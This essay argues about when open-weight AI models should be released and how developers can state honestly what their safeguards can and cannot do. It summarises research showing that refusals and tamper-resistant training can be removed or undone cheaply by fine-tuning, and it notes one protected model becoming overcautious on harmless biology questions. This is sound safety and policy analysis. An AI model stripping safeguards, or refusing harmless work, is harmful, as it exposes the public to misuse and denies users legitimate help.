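Both sides can accept that a model should stay private if its release would probably cause a catastrophe. They disagree about how likely a catastrophe is, whether defenders gain more than attackers, and whether vetted access is an adequate substitute for the weights.

For hacking, the evidence favours delaying a model's release over restricting it permanently. Defenders need capable models to find flaws, and they can then fix each flaw for everyone, which makes attacks less likely to succeed even when the attacker has removed a model's safeguards. The length of the delay should depend on how many serious flaws defenders have fixed and how widely people have installed the updates. This may well take longer than two weeks.

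The case for withholding model weights is much stronger in biology. A vaccine or a better ventilation system takes far longer to deliver than a software update, and honest users outside a few specialised fields have little need for the most dangerous knowledge. If a developer can't show that the model lacks that knowledge and would be hard to retrain to acquire it, the developer should keep the weights private and offer researchers supervised access. Effective filtering of the training data could let the developer release a model that keeps its other abilities.

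Withholding a model also works only while other developers withhold theirs. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* expresses doubt that open-weight AI can last in the long term, but says there is no need to spend political effort on banning it immediately. That position is reasonable as long as the available models can't help a user cause a catastrophe. Once one developer publishes a model that can, the others can't prevent much harm by withholding theirs, so any agreement to withhold such models has to be in place before that happens.

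## How to state a safeguard's limits honestly

A developer that releases a model has to tell people what its safeguards can do. If the developer overstates what they can do, a parent may let a child use the model alone, or a business may decide it doesn't need its own filter. Users can hardly notice a safeguard such as data filtering, so if it makes them careless, that will probably be because of what the developer claimed about it.

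### Low-tar cigarettes

From 1967, the US Federal Trade Commission, which polices advertising, measured the tar in cigarette smoke with a machine that took a two-second puff every minute. Cigarette companies quoted the results in advertisements and sold brands with low readings as "light". Many of these cigarettes had tiny holes in the filter that let in air and diluted the smoke.

Smokers of light cigarettes wanted their usual amount of nicotine, so they puffed harder and more often than the testing machine did, and their fingers and lips often covered the filter's ventilation holes. A smoker could get about as much tar from a light cigarette as from a regular one. Some people also switched to light cigarettes when they might otherwise have quit.

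In 2006 a federal judge, Gladys Kessler, ruled that the main US cigarette companies had deceived the public by marketing light cigarettes as less harmful while knowing that smokers compensated for the lower readings. Kessler barred the companies from using words such as "light", "mild" and "low tar", and an appeals court upheld most of the ruling in 2009. In a separate case, *Altria v. Good* (2008), the Supreme Court let smokers sue over the word "light" under a state law against deceptive practices, but didn't decide whether the word was deceptive.

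Smoking machines accurately measured the tar they drew from a cigarette, but smokers took the readings for the amount a person would inhale. A refusal rate can mislead people in the same way. It describes an unaltered copy of the model, but readers may assume it also applies to copies that users have altered.

The machine also gave companies a reason to design cigarettes that did well on the test. Casper and colleagues warn that without common tests of how open-weight models behave after tampering, developers have a similar incentive to use superficial safeguards to do well on evaluations.

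### Labels for pills, sunscreen and safes

The FDA lets a company call an opioid pill "abuse-deterrent" if studies show that its design meaningfully discourages misuse. In its 2015 guidance, the agency explains that this doesn't mean abuse-proof, because the pill still has to deliver the drug to patients and some misuse may therefore always be possible. According to the label of the reformulated OxyContin, the design should make the pill harder to inject or snort, but people can still misuse it in both ways or by swallowing it. The label covers only the pill, not the harm from heroin or other drugs that people may take instead.

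Sunscreen labels are more exact. In 2011 the FDA banned the words "waterproof" and "sweatproof", because all sunscreen eventually washes off. A company can write "water resistant" only if it also gives a time, either 40 or 80 minutes, based on how long the sunscreen keeps its stated protection on volunteers in water. The company must also state on the label when to reapply it.

Underwriters Laboratories (UL), a testing company, rates safes by how long they resist a burglar. A safe rated TL-15 can withstand 15 minutes of attack by an expert with a limited set of common burglary tools, as Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025) explain in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*. The 15 minutes include only the time the expert spends working on the safe. UL has separate ratings for safes that resist cutting torches, so a buyer knows not to expect a TL-15 safe to resist them.

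| Product | What it should withstand | Conditions | How long | Who tests it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opioid pill | Attempts to snort or inject it | Crushing and dissolving | No time given | The company, with FDA review |
| Sunscreen | Swimming and sweating | Immersion in water | 40 or 80 minutes | The company, using the FDA's method |
| TL-15 safe | An expert burglar | A limited set of tools | 15 minutes of work | UL |

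A developer can describe a model's safeguard by stating whom it should stop, what resources that person has, how long it should hold and who tested it.

Qi and colleagues distinguish between preventing an ordinary user from removing a safeguard by accident and preventing any attacker from removing it on purpose. A safeguard that survives a company's routine fine-tuning is useful even if an attacker can defeat it, and the developer can honestly claim that much.

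Knowing how long protection will hold against an attack is less reassuring for a model than for a safe. A safe that holds for fifteen minutes may give the police time to respond to an alarm, and breaking into it doesn't open any others. Nobody interrupts a person who is altering a model at home, and others can download the result. The developer should therefore say how long the safeguard is likely to delay the first person, and assume that it won't delay anyone else once that person has removed it.

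### Why durability tests mislead

Qi and colleagues re-tested TAR and RepNoise, two methods for making safeguards hard to remove, using models that the methods' inventors had published. They also looked into why the original tests, including those in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa and colleagues, 2025), had made the safeguards seem so durable.

One reason was luck, since fine-tuning usually has a random element and the same attack can fail once and succeed the next time. The TAR model began with a score of about 25% on the WMDP biology questions, the same as guessing. In three of the inventors' tests, attempts to restore its knowledge either failed completely or raised the score to about 45%. Qi and colleagues ran each of the three attacks five times, and the best run of each exceeded 60%, close to the model's score before protection. The inventors hadn't misreported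 anything, since their results were within the range that Qi and colleagues found. But they had run too few tests, given that an attacker can try again.

The way a tester asks questions can also hide what a model knows. An early version of TAR scored about 25% when the researchers gave it bare multiple-choice questions and checked only which letter it favoured. It scored over 45% when they used its normal chat format and read the whole answer. A newer version of TAR fixed this problem but became overcautious with harmless biology questions, a side effect that a test of dangerous knowledge alone would miss.

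About three-quarters of the questions in RepNoise's test also appeared in the model's training material, so the test was a poor guide to how the model would handle new questions.

Averages can hide a failure too. The TAR paper reports the average result against 28 simulated attackers. Twenty were variations on one approach and used the same trainingData, and only two used the approach that reliably broke the safeguard. Suppose, hypothetically, that those two raise the model's score to 60% and the other 26 leave it at 25%. The average is 27.5%, which looks like success, but a real attacker would use the approach that works and get 60%.

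Finally, the inventors overstated what their methods did. Both methods were meant to remove harmful information from the model, but when Qi and colleagues fine-tuned the protected models on material without this information, much of the lost ability came back. For RepNoise, 100 harmless examples were enough. The information must still have been in the weights, so a developer that tells the public its model has "unlearned" a subject may be wrong even if the model fails every question about it.

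Qi and colleagues recommend that testers repeat each attack and report the worst result, use well-tested software, and check for side effects. They also recommend that developers either test a wide range of attacks or limit their claims to the attacks they have tested. They examined only two methods, on fairly small models, but most of the mistakes they describe could happen in a test of any safeguard.

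### Measuring a model before and after tampering

Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025), in *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, measured how much more dangerous a model becomes once someone removes its refusals. They call the difference the safety gap. Since they couldn't safely publish a test with real weapons questions and correct answers, they combined two substitutes:

**Effective dangerous ability = share of dangerous requests the model complies with × accuracy on related harmless questions**

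They tried this on Meta's Llama 3 models, which ranged from 1 billion to 405 billion weights. Most of the original models complied with fewer than 5% of dangerous biology requests, and the stripped versions complied with up to 95%. Removing the refusals hardly changed what the models knew. Accuracy on the WMDP biology questions was about 55% for the smallest model and 85% for the largest. The table multiplies these accuracies by 5% and 95%, so its figures are rough upper estimates.

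| Model | As shipped | Without refusals |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion weights | 0.03 | 0.52 |
| 405 billion weights | 0.04 | 0.81 |

A developer that tested only the models as shipped would have had almost no warning that the larger one could do more damage. Tests on Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 models showed a similar pattern.

The product of the two numbers is a crude measure. A stripped model that knew nothing about biology could still score 0.24 by guessing. Answering harmless questions correctly also doesn't show that a model can help someone make a weapon. Dombrowski and colleagues acknowledge that their measure could be too high if models are worse at answering dangerous questions than harmless ones.

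A developer should publish how often the model complies and how often it answers correctly as separate numbers, both before and after tampering. If a model stripped of its safeguards complies with nearly every request and answers 85% of the questions correctly, refusal was its only protection. If it complies with nearly every request but answers no better than chance, it probably lacks the knowledge the questions test.

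The same four researchers had argued for this kind of reporting in *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (2025). They warned that a test without safeguards can only approximate the worst case, because testers can't be sure they have found everything a model can do. Tse and colleagues add that estimates of the remaining risk are less certain for open-weight models than for hosted ones, and that developers should make this uncertainty clear.

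A test report also needs to give a rough estimate of the time, money and skill that tampering takes, so that outsiders can understand it. Researchers often report the number of training steps instead, which can sound impressive. But Casper and colleagues point out that thousands of steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars, so "resists thousands of steps" could mislead the public as badly as "low tar" did.

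### What model cards leave out

The UK AI Security Institute has written an example checklist of questions for summarising how a developer managed the risks of an open-weight release. In the post introducing it, the institute names careful selection of training data and full-access audits, in which auditors can alter the weights as an attacker would, as among the most important measures. It also calls worst-case tests after malicious fine-tuning a crucial step before release.

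Few developers reported this kind of information in 2025. Casper and colleagues read the technical reports and model cards for ten widely downloaded language model families, each from a different organisation.

| Safety measure | Families whose documents mention it, out of ten |
|---|---|
| Selecting or filtering training data | 6 |
| Training the model to resist tampering | 0 |
| Testing the model after tampering | 1 |
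| Releasing the model in stages | 0 |
| Ways to trace the model and its copies | 0 |

Only the gpt-oss family had tests after tampering. The documentation for six families mentioned training data, but for two of them, Alibaba's Qwen3 and Google's Gemma 3, it did so in no more than three sentences.

Casper and colleagues note that a developer may have taken a measure without mentioning it. In several cases, though, developers who didn't mention tamper resistance seem not to have added any. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Protecting Safeguards from Fine tuning* (2025) found no tamper-resistant safeguards in DeepSeek's released models, Gemma 3 or Llama 4 Maverick. A later edition found none in gpt-oss either.

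Some developers mention a test but leave out what a reader would need to judge it. Dombrowski and colleagues found that Meta said it had assessed Llama's chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks but did not report its methods or results. They found no safety evaluations from DeepSeek for its R1 model.

Some reporting has improved since then. Moonshot published scores for Kimi K3.1 Pro with and without the cuts to its hacking skills, and Thinking Machines tested versions of Inkling that no longer refused. But *Beyond the Binary* found in 2026 that safety practices still varied widely among developers, who had no commonly adopted standards for deciding when or how to release advanced models openly.

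A developer can state a safeguard's limits honestly in one sentence. In October 2026 AISI summarised its tests of data filtering in open-weight protein models by calling the method "effective and selective, but not necessarily durable against fine-tuning", so even someone who reads only that sentence learns the main weakness.

### A sample statement

METR's *Safety and Security Framework* (2025) is a sample safety policy that real companies can adapt, written for a hypothetical AI developer. The statement below is also a sample, and shows how a developer might describe the safeguards on an open-weight language model called Wren. The model and all names and numbers in the statement are invented.

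> Wren refuses most harmful requests as shipped, but anyone can remove these refusals cheaply, and we expect altered copies to appear online within days. When we tested the original model in October 2026, it refused 91% of 2,000 harmful requests and 3% of 2,000 harmless ones. The refusals may discourage casual misuse, but they will not stop a determined person. Ordinary fine-tuning can also weaken them. After we trained Wren on customer-service conversations, it refused 74% of the harmful requests in the worst of ten runs. Anyone who fine-tunes Wren should rerun the safety test included in the download. Northfield, an outside laboratory with full access to the weights, removed the refusals at little cost, and the altered model refused 2% of the harmful requests. We also filtered hazardous biology out of the training data. On a test where guessing gets 25%, Wren scored 29% as shipped and 30%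 without its refusals. Northfield then spent two weeks and $20,000 trying to restore the missing knowledge, and its best attempt scored 48%. A similar model that we trained without the filter scored 71%. Someone with more money or better material could probably get further than Northfield did. We did not test Wren in languages other than English and Spanish, or with access to scientific papers, and we do not know how well these scores predict what a person could do in a real laboratory. We paid Northfield, but it chose its own methods and did not need our approval to publish. This statement covers only the original Wren 1.0 files.

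The opening paragraph should appear on the download page, since many people will never open the model card. The rest is for businesses, researchers and officials deciding how much to rely on Wren.

The last sentence matters because people will alter and repackage the model. A refusal rate of 91% is wrong for a copy with the safeguards removed and may be wrong for a fine-tuned one. Someone who uploads an altered version could easily copy the original statement along with the rest of the page, so hosting sites should ask for a new statement.

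A small developer may not be able to afford a laboratory like Northfield. It can still write, at no cost, "we have not tested what this model can do after someone alters it", which keeps readers from assuming that a good refusal rate means the model will stay safe once altered. It should also avoid words such as "tamper-proof", which overstate the protection.

### Whether candour helps attackers

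This kind of statement gives little help to people who want a model without refusals, though a developer might worry that it advertises the weakness of its safeguards. Thousands of such models are already on public websites, and anyone who doubts that a new model's refusals are removable can download it and test it. Silence is most likely to mislead parents, small businesses and officials, who have neither the time nor the skill to run such a test.

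Details of how a safeguard was defeated are more sensitive than the general admission that it can be. An account of how Northfield restored some of Wren's knowledge would help others repeat the work, so the statement gives only the rough cost and the result. Similarly, a buyer can learn from UL's rating how long a safe resisted attack and what kind of tools were used, but not where the expert drilled. Dombrowski and colleagues published the dangerous questions they used to test compliance but withheld the answers.

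Scores can also help an attacker choose between models. If Wren reaches 48% after two weeks of work and a rival reaches 71% as soon as someone removes its refusals, the attacker will pick the rival. This is a good reason to assess the danger before release and keep the weights private if the result is alarming. It doesn't do much to justify hiding the score of a released model, because a capable attacker could measure it privately while defenders remained unaware of the danger.

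Software security researchers usually keep a new flaw secret until the maker has fixed it. This works less well for released model weights, because the developer can't fix copies that people already have. A short delay might still give hosting sites and other defenders time to prepare, but after that, secrecy mainly protects the developer's reputation.

Developers may have a stronger commercial objection. A company that publishes Wren's statement could look worse than a competitor that says nothing, even if the competitor's model is more dangerous. The FDA avoided this problem with sunscreen by applying the same rule to every brand. Hosting sites could similarly add a few standard questions to every model's page and display "not tested" wherever a developer leaves an answer blank.

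### What the law asks of developers

The US FTC treats a claim or omission as deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that affects their choices. Companies also need a reasonable basis for factual claims before they make them. In 2025 the FTC brought a case against Workado, which had advertised 98% accuracy for a tool that detects AI-written text. According to the FTC, the tool was right only 53% of the time on general text because its developers had trained it mainly on academic writing.

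The Workado case suggests that a developer could get into legal trouble for quoting a refusal rate that holds only under narrow conditions. The FTC's standard doesn't mention removable safeguards or require developers to publish a refusal rate. The EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive also bans businesses from misleading consumers by what they claim or leave out, but it isn't specific to AI models.

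Qi and colleagues describe an argument that developers could be liable for negligence if they fail to protect their models against misuse through easy fine-tuning. A California bill, SB 1047, would have imposed duties of this kind on developers of the largest models, but the governor vetoed it in 2024.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, and companies can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act. Its Safety and Security chapter applies to models that pose systemic risks, meaning the most capable ones. Companies that sign must write a safety framework before release, then identify, assess, reduce and transparently report the risks, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*.

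Publishing the weights doesn't exempt a model from this chapter. The code exempts many open-source models from some of its documentation requirements, but not models with systemic risk. Under the chapter, safeguards should be sufficiently robust to adversarial pressure, such as fine-tuning attacks. It would be hard to meet that standard with ordinary refusals in an open-weight model, so a developer would need other evidence that the risk is acceptable, such as tests showing that the model lacks dangerous abilities. Companies also have to describe the limitations of their safeguards, but in a report to the EU's AI Office, not on the download page.

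Responsibility can also pass to someone who alters the model. Tse and colleagues explain that under the EU's rules, a company that significantly changes a model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk becomes the provider of the new version. A business that fine-tunes Wren heavily might therefore have to assess the result itself rather than rely on the original developer's statement.

In its guidance, China's national committee on cybersecurity standards comes closer to asking for a public statement. Tse and colleagues report that it wants model providers and open-source communities to tell users about the risks and security responsibilities that come with a downloaded model, and to specify which uses they prohibit.
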